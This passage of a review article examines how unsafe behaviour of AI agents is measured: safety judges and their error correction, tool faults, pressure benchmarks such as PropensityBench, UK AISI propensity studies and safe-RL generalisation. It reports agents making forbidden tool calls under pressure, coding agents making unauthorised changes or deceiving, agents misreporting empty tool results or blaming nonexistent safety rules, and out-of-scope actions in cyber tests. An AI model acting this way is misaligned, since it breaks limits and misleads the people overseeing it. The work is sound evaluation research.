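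Another approach is to make the rare behaviour more common and then correct the estimate. Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, altered a model's internal activity to make harmful answers more likely, sampled from the altered model, and weighted each answer by how much less likely the original model was to produce it. With 500 samples they could estimate probabilities of around 1 in 10,000. They also found that an innocent rewording of one harmful question raised the estimated risk for Llama-3.1-8B from about 1 in 8 million to 28%. A rate measured on one wording of a task may therefore be a poor guide to the rate on another.

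Angell and colleagues needed access to the model's weights and tested only single replies. They show how to extend the formula to conversations by multiplying the importance weights from every turn. Over a long episode, those products could vary so much between runs that a few runs would determine almost the entire estimate, as with the reweighted runs of Design A.

### Final states and judges

Wrong labels can distort a measured rate no matter how many runs it is based on. When Princeton's researchers limited their tests to tasks they had verified to be free of grading errors, almost every agent's safety score improved.

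A researcher can label an episode with a script that inspects the final state, or with a judge that reads the whole record. Like a list of forbidden tools, the script covers only what its author foresaw. It also misses failed attempts at unsafe actions and can't distinguish an agent that avoided a danger from one that never reached it. A judge can catch those attempts and make that distinction, but it is sometimes wrong.

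*OpenAgentSafety* (Vijayvargiya, Soni and colleagues, 2025) used both methods on the same episodes. Its 356 tasks run in sealed containers with a real command line, file system and browser, copies of workplace websites, and simulated colleagues who may try to manipulate the agent. For each task, a script checks the final state for specific harm. GPT-4.1 also classifies the agent's reasoning and actions as safe, unsafe and completed, unsafe but only attempted, or a failure before reaching any danger. The unsafe rates below, in percent, cover only the tasks in which the agent reached the danger.

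| Model | Unsafe, by judge | Unsafe, by final state | Judge saw safety, script found harm | Failed before the danger |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 49.1 | 49.1 | 15.0 | 39.7 |
| Claude Sonnet 3.7 | 51.2 | 32.9 | 9.2 | 40.3 |
| GPT-5 | 52.6 | 52.2 | 13.8 | 34.8 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 62.2 | 32.4 | 6.9 | 46.3 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 62.8 | 32.8 | 6.7 | 48.9 |
| GPT-4o | 65.8 | 32.6 | 5.7 | 45.0 |
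| o3-mini | 72.7 | 32.3 | 6.6 | 43.3 |

The two methods rank the models almost in reverse. The judge rated Claude Sonnet 4 and GPT-5 among the three safest, but they did the most harm when measured by final state. This may be partly because weaker agents attempt unsafe actions but fail to complete them. The judge also missed completed harm more often for these two models than for the others. Claude Sonnet 4's rate was 49.1% by both methods, so the 15% of cases the judge missed must have been offset by others in which only the judge saw a problem. The 356 tasks also grew out of 80 hand-written originals that GPT-4o varied, so they provide less independent evidence than their number suggests.

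To check the judge, GPT-4.1, two experts labelled a random sample of 100 GPT-4o episodes and agreed with each other 94% of the time. They classed 71.7% of episodes as unsafe, 7.6% as safe and 20.7% as having failed before reaching the danger. The judge's figures were 35.9%, 21.7% and 42.4%. Among episodes that reached the danger, the unsafe rate was about 90% by the experts' labels and 62% by the judge's. The judge often treated a login problem or a tool error as a sign that the agent had made no progress. It also tended to miss cases in which the agent carried out an unsafe request without first agreeing to it in words.

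### Correcting for an imperfect judge

A judge's errors can be corrected on average if someone knows how common they are. Let sensitivity $s$ be the share of unsafe episodes that the judge flags, and specificity $c$ the share of safe episodes that it leaves unflagged. With a true unsafe rate $r$, the judge flags a share

$$f = s\,r + (1-c)(1-r).$$

Suppose the true rate is 2%, sensitivity is 80% and specificity is 97%. Of 1,000 episodes, 20 are unsafe and the judge flags 16 of them. It also flags about 29 of the 980 safe ones. The reported rate is about 4.5%, more than twice the true one, and nearly two thirds of the flagged episodes are false alarms. With this judge, any true rate below 13% comes out too high and any rate above 13% too low. Solving for $r$ gives

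$$r = \frac{f + c - 1}{s + c - 1},$$

which here is $(0.0454 - 0.03)/0.77 = 2\%$. *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) describes this formula, the Rogan–Gladen estimator, as the classic way to estimate how common something is from an imperfect test.

The correction removes the bias but increases the uncertainty. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, give the variance of the corrected rate, which combines the chance error in the test runs with the error in $s$ and $c$. If people have labelled $m_1$ unsafe and $m_0$ safe episodes to estimate these two, it is

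$$\frac{\frac{f(1-f)}{n} + (1-r)^2\,\frac{c(1-c)}{m_0} + r^2\,\frac{s(1-s)}{m_1}}{(s+c-1)^2}.$$

With 1,000 test runs, 200 labelled safe episodes and 50 labelled unsafe ones, the standard error is 1.8 percentage points, almost as large as the 2% rate. Most of this error comes from uncertainty about specificity, so most labelling time is better spent on safe episodes. Even unlimited test runs would only reduce the standard error to 1.5 points.

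Comparing designs also takes more runs when the judge is imperfect. Under the reference mix, the measured rates would be 4.8% for Design A and 5.4% for Design B. This gap is smaller than the true one and the measurements are noisier, so detecting it would take about 23,000 runs of each design instead of 7,500, even if the judge's accuracy were known exactly.

### When the judge's accuracy changes

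Lee and colleagues show that the correction still works when the true rate changes between the labelled episodes and the test, provided that $s$ and $c$ stay the same. This is useful for studying shifts, where researchers expect the unsafe rate to change. But a shift also changes what the episodes look like, which can change $s$ and $c$. If error messages in the records lead the judge to flag more safe episodes, its specificity might fall from 97% to 94%. With a true rate still at 2%, the judge would then flag 7.5% of episodes, and the old correction would give an estimate of 5.8%, almost three times the true rate, even though the agent's behaviour hadn't changed.

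Quiet faults could instead hide most of a real increase. Suppose the true rate doubles from 2% to 4%, but sensitivity falls to 50% because a deletion based on a false report of success looks reasonable. The corrected rate would be only 2.4%.

A safety judge's error rate can change with the responses it grades. *Know Thy Judge* (Eiras, Zemour et al., 2025) found that changing only the style of a model's output could raise the share of harmful responses that a judge missed by up to 24 percentage points. *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) reports that judges performed close to chance on responses from unfamiliar attacks and models. Both studies concern text responses rather than tool calls, so the size of the effect may differ for agents.

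Comparisons between models can go wrong in the same way. Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, studied judges that marked two models' answers to exam questions. In biology, one judge's value of $s + c - 1$, which is 0 for guessing and 1 for perfect judging, was 0.09 for one model's answers and 0.38 for the other's. When Fiedler corrected both models' scores with a shared estimate of judge accuracy, one biology comparison gave a confident but wrong result about which model was better. Labeling some episodes by hand for each design and in each condition addresses this problem, but it gives up much of the saving from using a judge.

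### The same scenarios in two pipelines

Even with plenty of runs and good labels, two teams may get different rates because they built the environment differently. The AI safety institutes of Singapore and South Korea tested this in 2026. *An Evaluation of Data Leakage Risks in Tool-Using LLM Agents* (Baek, Noh and colleagues) describes 12 routine office and customer-service tasks in which an agent could leak sensitive data without anyone attacking it. Both institutes ran the same three unnamed models ten times per task, with the same fourth model as judge and simulated user. Each institute built its own software for running the agent, its own tools and its own connection to the simulated user. The table gives the percentage of runs that met every safety criterion and the percentage that met every criterion for doing the task correctly.

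| Tasks written by | Model | Fully safe, Singapore's runs | Fully safe, Korea's runs | Fully correct, Singapore's runs | Fully correct, Korea's runs |
|---|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Singapore | A | 51.7 | 56.7 | 38.3 | 41.7 |
| Singapore | B | 100.0 | 98.3 | 58.3 | 35.0 |
| Singapore | C | 55.0 | 47.5 | 50.0 | 43.3 |
| Korea | A | 46.4 | 40.0 | 71.4 | 70.0 |
| Korea | B | 60.0 | 52.9 | 74.5 | 66.7 |
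| Korea | C | 36.5 | 38.0 | 65.4 | 50.0 |

Baek and colleagues take the differences between the two pipelines as a sign of how hard it is to reproduce results. That seems too pessimistic for safety. Each figure comes from at most 60 runs, so the difference between two rates near 50% has a standard error of about 9 points, and no safety rate differs by more than 7.5. Model B was the safest in both pipelines on both sets of tasks, although Models A and C swapped ranks on Singapore's. Correctness varied more. Model B's rate dropped from 58.3% in one pipeline to 35.0% in the other, which is about 2.6 standard errors if the runs are independent, so a builder who saw only one pipeline's results would judge the model quite differently depending on which pipeline it was.

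Similar safety rates can also come from different tests. On Korea's tasks, Model C was fully safe in 36.5% of runs in one pipeline and 38.0% in the other. But 19.1% of the safety criteria never applied in Korea's pipeline because the agent hadn't reached the relevant step, compared with 2.5% in Singapore's. Singapore's pipeline excluded 17 of its 180 runs on these tasks for exceeding a limit, while Korea's excluded none. The simulated user also made errors. In about 5% of Singapore's runs it began acting as the assistant, and in one Korean task it confirmed a flight reservation that didn't exist.

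The judge did far better here than in *OpenAgentSafety*, perhaps because it answered narrow factual questions, such as whether an email contained an API key. In a sample of runs, it agreed with a human on 99.3% of criteria in Singapore's pipeline and 95.6% in Korea's. These figures can overstate the judge's accuracy, because agents met at least 80% of the safety criteria, and a judge that never flagged anything would therefore agree with people most of the time. Small errors also add up over a run, and in Singapore's sample the judge and the human fully agreed on only 91.7% of runs. In Korea's sample, agreement was 98.5% for model A but 91.9% for model B, and a difference like this can distort a comparison between models.

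Most of the remaining disagreements were about what a criterion meant. In one run, an agent had to summarise a list of software issues without revealing the secrets they contained, but it read only the titles. The judge called this safe because no secret got out, while the human marked the criterion as not applicable because the agent had never handled a secret. Which label is right depends on whether researchers count runs in which the agent never reached an opportunity to act unsafely, so more runs or a more accurate judge wouldn't settle it.

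## Do tool failures and pressure make agents act less safely?

If the incident agent's log reader breaks and the agent stops work, it has failed its task but done no harm. Most experiments that break an agent's tools record whether it finished the task, noticed the fault or described it honestly. Few count unsafe actions. Experiments that put agents under pressure do count forbidden tool calls, but they often change several things at once, so it is hard to tell whether pressure caused the extra calls.

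### What agents notice

*Loud Failures, Quiet Failures* tested six models on 24 multi-step tasks, such as trading shares or booking travel, in 1,920 runs. Most runs contained one fault, usually early on, after which the tools worked normally. Three kinds of fault were loud: a timeout, a missing tool and a renamed parameter. The quiet kind returned a wrong value of the right type, such as a number off by 20–60% or a list with an item missing. A judge that didn't know which runs had faults read the agent's next message and decided whether the agent had treated the result as a problem.

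Agents reported a problem in 91.3% of runs with a loud fault, which produces an error message, and 58.8% of runs with a quiet one, where the tool returns a wrong value. They also reported a problem in 26.8% of fault-free runs. If agents raise false alarms at that rate whatever the tool returns, they detected only about 44% of the wrong values. The rates for the three loud faults were within one percentage point of each other, although a timeout calls for a retry and a missing tool calls for a new plan. Agents seem to react mostly to the error message itself.

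The effect on task outcomes was smaller. A run counted as recovered if it ended in the same state as a fault-free run of the same model on the same task. Two fault-free runs agreed only 63.3% of the time, which is the baseline for comparison. Runs with a wrong value recovered 60.4% of the time, which is within ordinary variation. Only a missing tool clearly lowered recovery, to 39.9%. Recovery measures task success rather than safety, and it can miss cases where an agent repeats a wrong value to the user, because doing so changes nothing in the environment. The incident agent, by contrast, would use the value to decide whether to delete a disk.

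Neither using reasoning models nor instructing agents to check every tool result helped. Reasoning models, which deliberate at length before they act, noticed faults 9.3 percentage points less often than their non-reasoning counterparts. They changed their next action 10.4 points more often, but recovered about equally often. The instruction made no detectable difference to either version of Claude Haiku 4.5, the only model that received it.

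### Where a fault sends the next action

Xu, Pedersen and colleagues (2026), in *Robustness Analysis of Agentic AI to Inconsistent and Incomplete Tool Responses*, came closer to measuring safety by examining which action the agent was likely to take next. They replayed the correct sequence of tool calls in 53 customer-service tasks, altered one tool's reply about an order, and computed the probability that Qwen3-8B, a small open model, would choose each of 17 actions next. Everything before the altered reply was identical, so any immediate change in those probabilities came from that reply.

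When an error message replaced the order, the agent's most likely action changed at 28 decision points. At 16 of these, the new action was to call a tool that reads the current state, usually the same lookup that had just failed. When the reply contained a false order status, the most likely action changed 15 times. None of the new actions was a check of the current state, and nine were actions that alter stored data. A false payment identifier never changed the most likely action.

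The difference between the two false values makes sense, because an order's status determines what the agent may do with it. A shop might let customers cancel a pending order but not a delivered one. An agent that relies on a false status can follow every rule it was given and still cancel an order it shouldn't. In some of the tasks, the customer's description of the order conflicted with the false status, so the agent could have detected the error. In others, nothing contradicted the status, and the agent would not have been at fault for a wrong cancellation.

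These counts are small. A false status changed the agent's preference in only 15 of at least 149 decisions. Xu and colleagues also kept the agent on the correct path throughout, so it never took an unsafe action. Their results show a plausible way for quiet faults to lead to unsafe actions in one small model. In SSCBench, agents accepted every false report of success that they hadn't checked in time, which is consistent with this.

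### Empty replies

A tool can also fail while reporting success. *Guardrails as Scapegoats* (Singh, 2026) tested GPT-4o, GPT-4o mini and two Llama 3 models with 12 simulated business tools. Each tool returned a success code along with an empty list, a null value, an unfamiliar error code or a fragment of a record. In 56.6% of the 396 usable runs, the agent presented this as a real answer, for instance by saying that a customer had no transactions. In 43.2%, it said the lookup had failed.

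Singh classes the presented answers as fabrication, which is a little harsh because many services return an empty list when there is nothing to find, and the agents had no other tool to check with. The difference between the two classes is also small. "There is no profile data available" counted as fabrication, while a reply that the agent was unable to retrieve the profile counted as honest.

But the ambiguity is dangerous for an agent that can act. If the incident agent asks which services are using a volume and receives an empty list, it may conclude that none are, and so see no main reason left to keep the volume. Singh's agents had nothing to delete, so the experiment measures how honest their replies were, not how often they would act unsafely.

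In one of the 396 replies, the agent blamed the failure on a safety or permission rule that didn't exist. After Singh added a line to the prompt about protecting privacy and data security, the agent did so in 15 of 380 replies (3.95%). Nine of the 15 concerned medical records, including one in which the agent blamed "privacy and security protocols" for its failure to retrieve a patient's allergies. Such replies do no direct damage, but a researcher who counts refusals as evidence of caution would mistake these tool failures for careful behavior.

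### Faulty requests

Faults can also come from the user's request. *DRIFT-BENCH* (Bao, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) took 350 solvable tasks and rewrote the requests to obscure what the user wanted, add a false assumption, remove or garble a necessary value, or make the wording ambiguous. Seven models, including GPT-5.2 and DeepSeek-V3.2, attempted the tasks. Some tasks involved an operating system or database that the agent could inspect, and others involved outside services that it could reach only through fixed calls.

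Task success fell sharply when requests were faulty. On the operating-system and database tasks, GPT-5.2 succeeded 91% of the time with the original requests and 46–58% of the time with the faulty ones. The average model lost 41–50% of its original success rate on these tasks, depending on the fault, and 13–34% on the service tasks. Some of this loss is unavoidable, since an agent that can't ask questions can't reliably recover a value that only the user knows.

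Bao and colleagues calculate a safe action rate over tasks that involve high-risk tools. A task counts as safe if the agent never calls such a tool, or if it first asks the user an effective question. The rate was nearly 60% when the user's aim was unclear, but only about 29% when the request contained a false assumption or lacked a value. In one run where the agent wasn't allowed to ask questions, DeepSeek-V3.2 had to fill a database column with a "sensible" value. It noted that the request was ambiguous and could have stopped, but it copied a value from another row because both rows listed the same number of games played.

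These rates compare one kind of faulty request with another. They don't show that faulty requests make agents less safe than clear ones, because using a high-risk tool immediately may be right when the request is clear. The measure also gives full credit for one good question, even if the agent then does the wrong thing.

Letting agents ask questions improved task success on the operating-system and database tasks, by about 19 points on average when a value was missing or garbled and about 9 points when the user's aim was unclear. On the service tasks it often lowered success, which Bao and colleagues call a "Clarification Paradox". The average drop was 25 points for ambiguous wording, but individual models showed a different pattern.

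| Model | Success without questions (%) | Success with questions (%) |
|---|---:|---:|
| GPT-5.2 | 49.2 | 50.9 |
| GLM-4.7 | 72.7 | 71.3 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 72.4 | 71.4 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 45.7 | 34.9 |
| Qwen3 | 75.3 | 31.8 |
| Llama 4 | 68.2 | 6.4 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 64.3 | 5.3 |

Three models account for over 90% of the drop, while GPT-5.2, GLM-4.7 and DeepSeek-V3.2 barely changed. Bao and colleagues traced some of the failures to agents that stopped writing tool calls in the required format once they could also ask questions, and others to agents that gave up too early. Builders can fix a format problem, so it is not a reason to stop agents from asking questions. The safe action rate counts asking first as safe by definition, so it remains unclear whether asking prevents unsafe actions.

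### Pressure when the safe tool fails

*PropensityBench* (Sehwag, Shabihi et al., 2025) measured forbidden actions directly. In each scenario, the agent has a safe tool and a harmful one that would complete the same task. The agent's instructions forbid the harmful tool by name and describe the damage it would cause. The safe tool always returns an error message stating that the fault is in the service behind the tool, not in the agent's call. The agent can't complete the task safely, so the right response is to give up.

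The agent then receives up to 12 messages pressing it to finish, each more insistent than the last and many from more senior people. Depending on the run, the messages stress a deadline, financial losses, scarce resources, a reward of greater authority, a threat to replace the agent, or weak oversight. Across 12 models, agents made a harmful call in an average of 18.6% of scenarios without these messages and 46.9% with them. The average was 64.2% when the harmful tool also had a harmless-sounding name.

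The first three columns of figures below show the measured percentages for seven of the models. The last column shows what the percentage would be after 13 rounds if each round independently carried the risk measured without pressure.

| Model | No pressure | Pressure | Pressure, harmless name | 13 rounds at the no-pressure risk |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| o3 | 2.2 | 10.5 | 40.3 | 25 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 3.6 | 12.2 | 47.1 | 38 |
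| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 3.7 | 77.8 | 78.6 | 39 |
| GPT-4o | 4.7 | 46.1 | 61.4 | 47 |
| o4-mini | 7.8 | 15.8 | 59.3 | 65 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 37.1 | 79.0 | 84.3 | over 99 |
| Qwen3 8B | 57.8 | 75.2 | 80.0 | over 99 |

The last column matters because a run without pressure lasts one round of at most 12 turns, while a run with pressure can last 13 such rounds, and a single harmful call in any round counts as a failure. Of the 12 models, only Gemini 2.0 Flash had a failure rate clearly higher than the additional rounds alone could produce. Pressure may still have affected the others. An agent that avoids harmful calls in one round is probably more likely than average to avoid them in the next, so 13 rounds without pressure would give lower figures than those in the column. But the rise from 18.6% to 46.9% combines the effect of pressure with the effect of more chances to fail. Sending 12 neutral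 reminders in place of the pressure messages would separate the two.

Sehwag and colleagues have some evidence that the messages mattered. For some models, over 90% of harmful calls came immediately after one. But a neutral reminder might have a similar effect, because each new message also prompts the agent to return to a task it may have abandoned. GPT-4o gave up in about half of its rounds, which was the correct response, but still made a harmful call in 46.1% of scenarios.

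Even the runs without pressure contained a persistent loud fault, so the 18.6% is the rate for agents whose safe tool keeps failing. Nobody measured how often the same agents would have chosen the harmful tool if the safe one had worked. This rate complicates the encouraging result from Xu and colleagues, whose agent responded to an error by reading again. Their agent had lost a piece of information, and the obvious way to recover it was to take another reading. When the only permitted way to finish a task keeps failing, retrying doesn't help, and the agent may look for another way to finish. Loud faults are probably safest when a retry can succeed or when the agent has no dangerous alternative.

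*What Breaks When LLMs Code?* (2026) describes similar behaviour in reported incidents with coding assistants. Agents that failed at complex tasks mostly resorted to unauthorised changes or deception. Setup and configuration work accounted for 155 unauthorised changes, 47 destructive deletions and 32 leaks of sensitive data. Because the collection contains only confirmed incidents, it can't show how often a failed task leads to one.

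### Tool names

The effect of the tool's name is easier to interpret, because runs with either name had the same number of rounds, the same messages and the same warnings. For instance, Sehwag and colleagues renamed the harmful tool force_privilege_escalation_for_log_access to enable_direct_log_access_mode. Renaming the harmful tools in this way raised the share of scenarios with a harmful call by 17.3 percentage points on average, and almost quadrupled it for o4-mini. When the researchers asked the models whether they were allowed to use the harmful tools, over 99% of the answers were no.

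They conclude that many models avoid alarming words more than they consider consequences. That fits the results for o3, o4-mini and Claude Sonnet 4, which were the safest models when the name gave a warning but whose rates of unsafe action rose by 30 to 44 points when it didn't. However, a new name can also change what a tool appears to do. *Crumbling Under Pressure* (Sehwag and Siegel, 2025) gives another pair of names, "use_fake_data" and "use_synthetic_data", and synthetic data has many legitimate uses. An agent may reasonably treat a name as evidence of what a tool does, although here the instructions told it exactly what harm the tool would do.

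Under either explanation, a builder who renames the incident agent's delete tool from "delete_volume" to "free_disk_space" could raise its unsafe action rate without changing the tool or the rules. Researchers who compare environments should keep tool names constant or test name changes separately.

### Pressure that makes agents more careful

Some kinds of pressure can lower the rate of unsafe actions. *The Causal Impact of Tool Affordance on Safety Alignment in LLM Agents* (Yu, Carroll and Bentley, 2026) tested Llama 3.1 70B and Mistral 7B with a bank transfer tool. The rules limited each transfer to $1,000 and forbade splitting a larger sum into several transfers. The table shows the percentage of runs in which the agent made or attempted a forbidden transfer.

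| How the request was framed | Llama 3.1 70B | Mistral 7B |
|---|---:|---:|
| Plain request | 63 | 0 |
| As an internal adjustment | 85 | 76 |
| With arithmetic to do first | 82 | 57 |
| With a claim of administrative authority | 44 | 26 |
| As an emergency | 12 | 18 |

Every framing made Mistral less safe than the plain request did, but Llama became much safer when the request claimed authority or described an emergency. This is possibly because urgent demands for money resemble scams, which safety training may cover, but the experiment can't confirm this. The two framings that raised the rate of unsafe actions most in both models put no pressure on the agent. They made it harder to see that the rule applied, either by labeling the transfer differently or by requiring the agent to work out the amount.

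Yu and colleagues attribute the violations to tool access itself. Without tools, Llama never advised breaking the rules, and Mistral did so in at most 18% of runs. But a model without a transfer tool can't make a forbidden transfer, so this compares what a model writes without tools to what it does with them. They also report that Llama attempted forbidden transfers in 82% of the arithmetic runs when software blocked them, and completed them in 41% when it didn't. They interpret the gap as harm that the blocking software prevents, which is hard to accept because the 41% comes from the setting designed to allow forbidden transfers.

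*MLLMs Fail to Refuse when Using Tools Agentically* (2026), a later study, measured the same outcome with and without tools and found a much smaller effect than the figures for Llama and Mistral would suggest. It tested models that process images as well as text on harmful requests from three datasets. With tools, the share of requests that the models failed to refuse rose by 5.7 percentage points on average, and it rose for every model on every dataset. For Claude Opus 4.6, it rose from 13.6% to 18.1%. Tool access therefore seems to weaken refusals in fairly recent models, but these figures do not measure how often the models acted unsafely.

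### Changing one feature at a time

The UK AI Security Institute tried to find out which features of a situation matter by varying them independently. Järviniemi, Makins and colleagues (2026), in *Propensity Inference*, built 11 environments in which a model could do something its users would disapprove of, such as hiding a message that recommends shutting the model down. They randomly varied 12 features of these environments and collected 628,653 samples from 23 models, the newest of which were Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.2. They then fitted the model

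$$P(\text{unsanctioned action}) = \frac{1}{1+\exp\!\left(-b-\sum_{i=1}^{12} c_i(F_i)\right)},$$

where $b$ sets the starting rate for a given model and environment, $F_i$ is the setting of feature $i$, and $c_i$ is the effect of that setting. The effects multiply the odds of an unsanctioned action. An odds ratio of 1.5 raises a rate of 1% to about 1.5%, and a rate of 50% to 60%.

The team had good reason to study ratios instead of the rates themselves, because the rates reflect environments designed to elicit bad behaviour. Their first environments usually produced no unsanctioned actions, so they revised them until some appeared. Revising them this way could also have biased the ratios. If the team had revised only a scenario with a threat to the model, the rate would probably have fallen when they removed the threat, even if the threat had no effect, because they had selected that exact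 scenario for its high rate. To avoid this, they judged each revision on randomly chosen models and combinations of features.

Giving the model a goal of its own raised the odds of unsafe behaviour by roughly 1.5 times in UK AISI's *How do environmental factors impact AI behaviour?*, as did a conflict between the model's aims and those of the people it worked for. When either feature had a large effect, it was in the expected direction 92% of the time. Instructions to consult people when uncertain, or to avoid actions that people would disapprove of, produced some of the largest reductions in unsafe behaviour. A builder can therefore make an agent more careful through its prompt, although a general instruction to check tool results had no effect in *Loud Failures, Quiet Failures*.

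Threats to the model had less consistent effects, and human review of its actions had small effects. But in PropensityBench, all six types of pressure raised the rate of harmful calls, including weaker oversight and threats of replacement. The two results are compatible if the repeated demand to finish an impossible task mattered more in PropensityBench than the particular threat or reward in each message. The length of the runs, which was the same for every type of pressure, could also explain why all six raised the rate.

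Some features had no consistent effect across developers. Adding irrelevant material to the environment increased unsanctioned actions in Anthropic's models, reduced them in Meta's and made almost no difference in Google's. Moving an agent from a tidy test company to a more realistic, cluttered one could therefore raise or lower its rate of unsanctioned actions, depending on who made the model.

An increase in unsanctioned behaviour can also include a good deal of caution. The effect of conflicting aims was especially large for the Claude 4.5 models in an environment where a user asks for an email opposing an urgent purchase. The models often asked for clarification before sending the email, and because the matter was urgent, this counted as an unsanctioned failure to send. Järviniemi and colleagues think this behaviour may have a benign explanation. Under a rule that counted unsafe tool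 calls instead, pausing to ask would have made an agent look safer.

### From older models to those of late 2026

Many of these experiments used models that are small or old by the standards of late 2026. There is little sign that newer models are safer, so the old results can't be assumed to be an upper limit on how often newer models act unsafely. Järviniemi and colleagues found no clear overall trend in how strongly incentives affect models as capabilities improve, but they found some evidence that more capable models react more to conflicting aims. In PropensityBench, a model's general ability was almost unrelated to its rate of harmful calls (a correlation of about 0.10).

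Recent models also differ greatly from each other, as GPT-5.6 Luna and DeepSeek V4 Pro did in how readily they accepted false reports in SSCBench. Figures such as Singh's 56.6% or the 63% for Llama 3.1 are therefore almost useless for predicting the rate for a particular newer model. The direction of an effect is more likely to hold for newer models, especially where a later study has found it again, as with tool access. The effect of harmless-sounding tool names was largest in some of the safest models of 2025, so it is worth testing again on current models.

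Current models still overstep their limits. *UK AI tests find Claude & GPT-5.6-Sol rogue actions* (Lagonsin, August 2026) reports that the UK institute reviewed 122 runs of cybersecurity tests by seven models, including Claude Mythos 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, and found 19 actions outside the permitted scope, in 10 of the runs. The agents had internet access and ran with misuse filters switched off. The count doesn't compare these conditions with stricter ones, so we can't tell from it which feature of the situation contributed.

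The most useful missing experiment on tool failures would give a current agent the same task and forbidden shortcut in three conditions: the safe tool works, returns an error, or reports success without doing anything. Each run would have the same number of turns and no pressure messages. PropensityBench already has the second condition, and its harmful tools could serve as the shortcut in the other two.

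## Does safe behaviour learned in one environment carry over to another?

An agent that acts unsafely in a new environment may have learned safe behaviour that did not carry over, or it may never have learned safe behaviour at all. To find out which, some teams train an agent themselves, measure how it behaves under the training conditions, and then change the conditions.

### Insulin for unfamiliar patients

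In *Safety Generalization Under Distribution Shift in Safe Reinforcement Learning*, Kwon, Lamp and Feng (2026) tested whether safe behaviour carries over to new conditions, using simulated diabetes patients. Their agents, which are not language models, read a patient's glucose level, recent insulin and meals, and recommend insulin doses and food. Patients differ in how strongly they respond to insulin, which the agents can't observe directly.

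The team trained agents with eight algorithms designed to respect safety limits. Each agent trained on a single patient, in episodes of one simulated day, and then treated new patients for seven days. The limits required glucose to stay between 70 and 180 mg/dL for more than 80% of the time, and a risk index that rises when glucose is dangerously low or high to stay below 5.

| Algorithm | Time in range, training patient (%) | Time in range, new patients (%) | Risk, training patient | Risk, new patients |
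|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| CUP | 89.4 | 77.7 | 3.3 | 5.9 |
| FOCOPS | 88.1 | 75.4 | 3.5 | 6.3 |
| CPO | 87.3 | 76.7 | 4.1 | 5.7 |
| PPO-Lag | 85.3 | 75.2 | 4.1 | 6.2 |
| CRPO | 84.9 | 74.5 | 4.1 | 6.1 |
| RCPO | 83.0 | 74.1 | 4.7 | 6.4 |
| TRPO-Lag | 82.8 | 74.4 | 4.8 | 6.6 |
| PCPO | 36.7 | 38.8 | 20.3 | 20.0 |

On average, seven of the eight algorithms met both limits on the training patient but broke both on new patients. The size of the drop is a poor measure by itself. PCPO, for example, showed no drop because it had never learned to control glucose.

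A wide safety margin in training didn't help much either. CUP, FOCOPS and CPO kept the training patient in range the longest, but their time in range also fell the most on new patients, and all seven algorithms ended up within four points of each other. Some of the drop may come from the longer test episodes rather than the new patients, since the agents had trained only on one-day episodes.

### What a constraint in training promises

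These algorithms look for the behaviour $\pi$ that earns the most reward while satisfying

$$\mathbb{E}_{\pi,P}\Big[\sum_t \gamma^t\, C(s_t,a_t)\Big] \le d,$$

where $C$ is the safety cost of an action, $\gamma$ gives later costs less weight, $d$ is the limit, and $P$ describes how the patient's body responds. The expectation is an average over episodes with the training patient. With a new patient $P$ changes, and the old inequality no longer applies.

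Suppose one unit of insulin lowers the training patient's glucose by 40 mg/dL, and the agent has learned to give two units when glucose is at 160. The patient ends at 80, which is safe. If the agent follows the same rule with a new patient whose glucose falls by 50 per unit, that patient ends at 60, which is too low.

A training result does limit the unsafe rate in a new environment if the two environments are similar enough. Let $\delta$ be the largest difference between the probabilities that they give to any set of episodes, with the agent unchanged. Then

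$$R_{\text{new}} \le R_{\text{train}} + \delta.$$

But small differences add up over an episode. If the environments differ by at most 1% in this sense at each step, $\delta$ can reach $1 - 0.99^{50}$, or 39%, over 50 steps. An unsafe rate of 2% in training could then rise to 41% after the shift. This is the worst case, and most shifts will have a smaller effect, but the training result doesn't rule it out. The same applies to a language-model agent that stays within a limit on unsafe actions in a benchmark.

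### Forecasting before acting

Kwon and colleagues also tested a run-time check. Before the agent recommends anything, a separate model forecasts the patient's glucose for each combination of the most likely doses and the meal options. The check makes an action less likely if the forecast falls below 80 or rises too high. The lower threshold is 80 rather than 70 to leave room for forecasting errors. If glucose is already below 60, the check blocks insulin and recommends carbohydrates, whatever the forecast.

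The check raised time in range by an average of 4.5 points for type 1 diabetes, 7.8 for type 2 with an insulin pump and 4.4 for type 2 without one. Of the 24 combinations of algorithm and diabetes type, 14 met both limits on average with the check, up from 2 without it. The check couldn't correct PCPO's behaviour, because it only chooses among actions the agent was already likely to take. For three algorithms treating patients without a pump, it made glucose more variable.

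A cruder check with fixed thresholds often did harm. It responded to high glucose with so much insulin that the patient's glucose dropped too far, then recommended food, and the level rose again.

Kwon and colleagues prove a guarantee for the forecasting check. Suppose that, with probability at least $1-\alpha$, the forecast never overestimates glucose by more than $\varepsilon$. If the check rejects every action with a forecast below $70 + \varepsilon$, any action it permits keeps glucose at 70 or above with probability at least $1-\alpha$. The guarantee holds however the agent was trained, provided the forecasts stay accurate for the new patient. The forecasting model adapts to each patient's recent readings, but an unannounced meal or acute stress could still make its forecasts inaccurate. The check used in the experiments was also weaker than the one in the theorem. It discouraged risky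 actions without forbidding them, and it stopped forecasting when glucose was between 60 and 80, where small errors had made it overreact.

### Training on altered tools

Language-model agents face changes in wording and software rather than changes to a body. Zhou and colleagues traced each of the 22 changes in AgentRobustBench to a bug report or a published study.

| What changes | The variations | Typical loss of accuracy (points) |
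|---|---|---:|
| Wording (4) | A typo or paraphrase in the request; a reworded description of a tool or a parameter | Under 5 |
| Tools on offer (6) | Five kinds of duplicate that share the right tool's name but have missing or wrong details; a similar but unsuitable tool | 10–20 |
| Tool descriptions (6) | A misleading note about cost or response time, each with three styles of tool name | About 40 |
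| First tool response (6) | A timeout, a rate limit, refused authorisation, a server error, a garbled reply, or a notice that a parameter is no longer valid | About 30 |

Larger models were more accurate on the unaltered tasks, but their accuracy didn't reliably fall less when the tasks were altered. The 32-billion-parameter version of LoopTool lost 39.6 points to runtime errors, compared with 29.6 for the 8-billion version and 27.6 for OpenAI's o4-mini. MUA-RL-32B did slightly better with the extra tools than without them.

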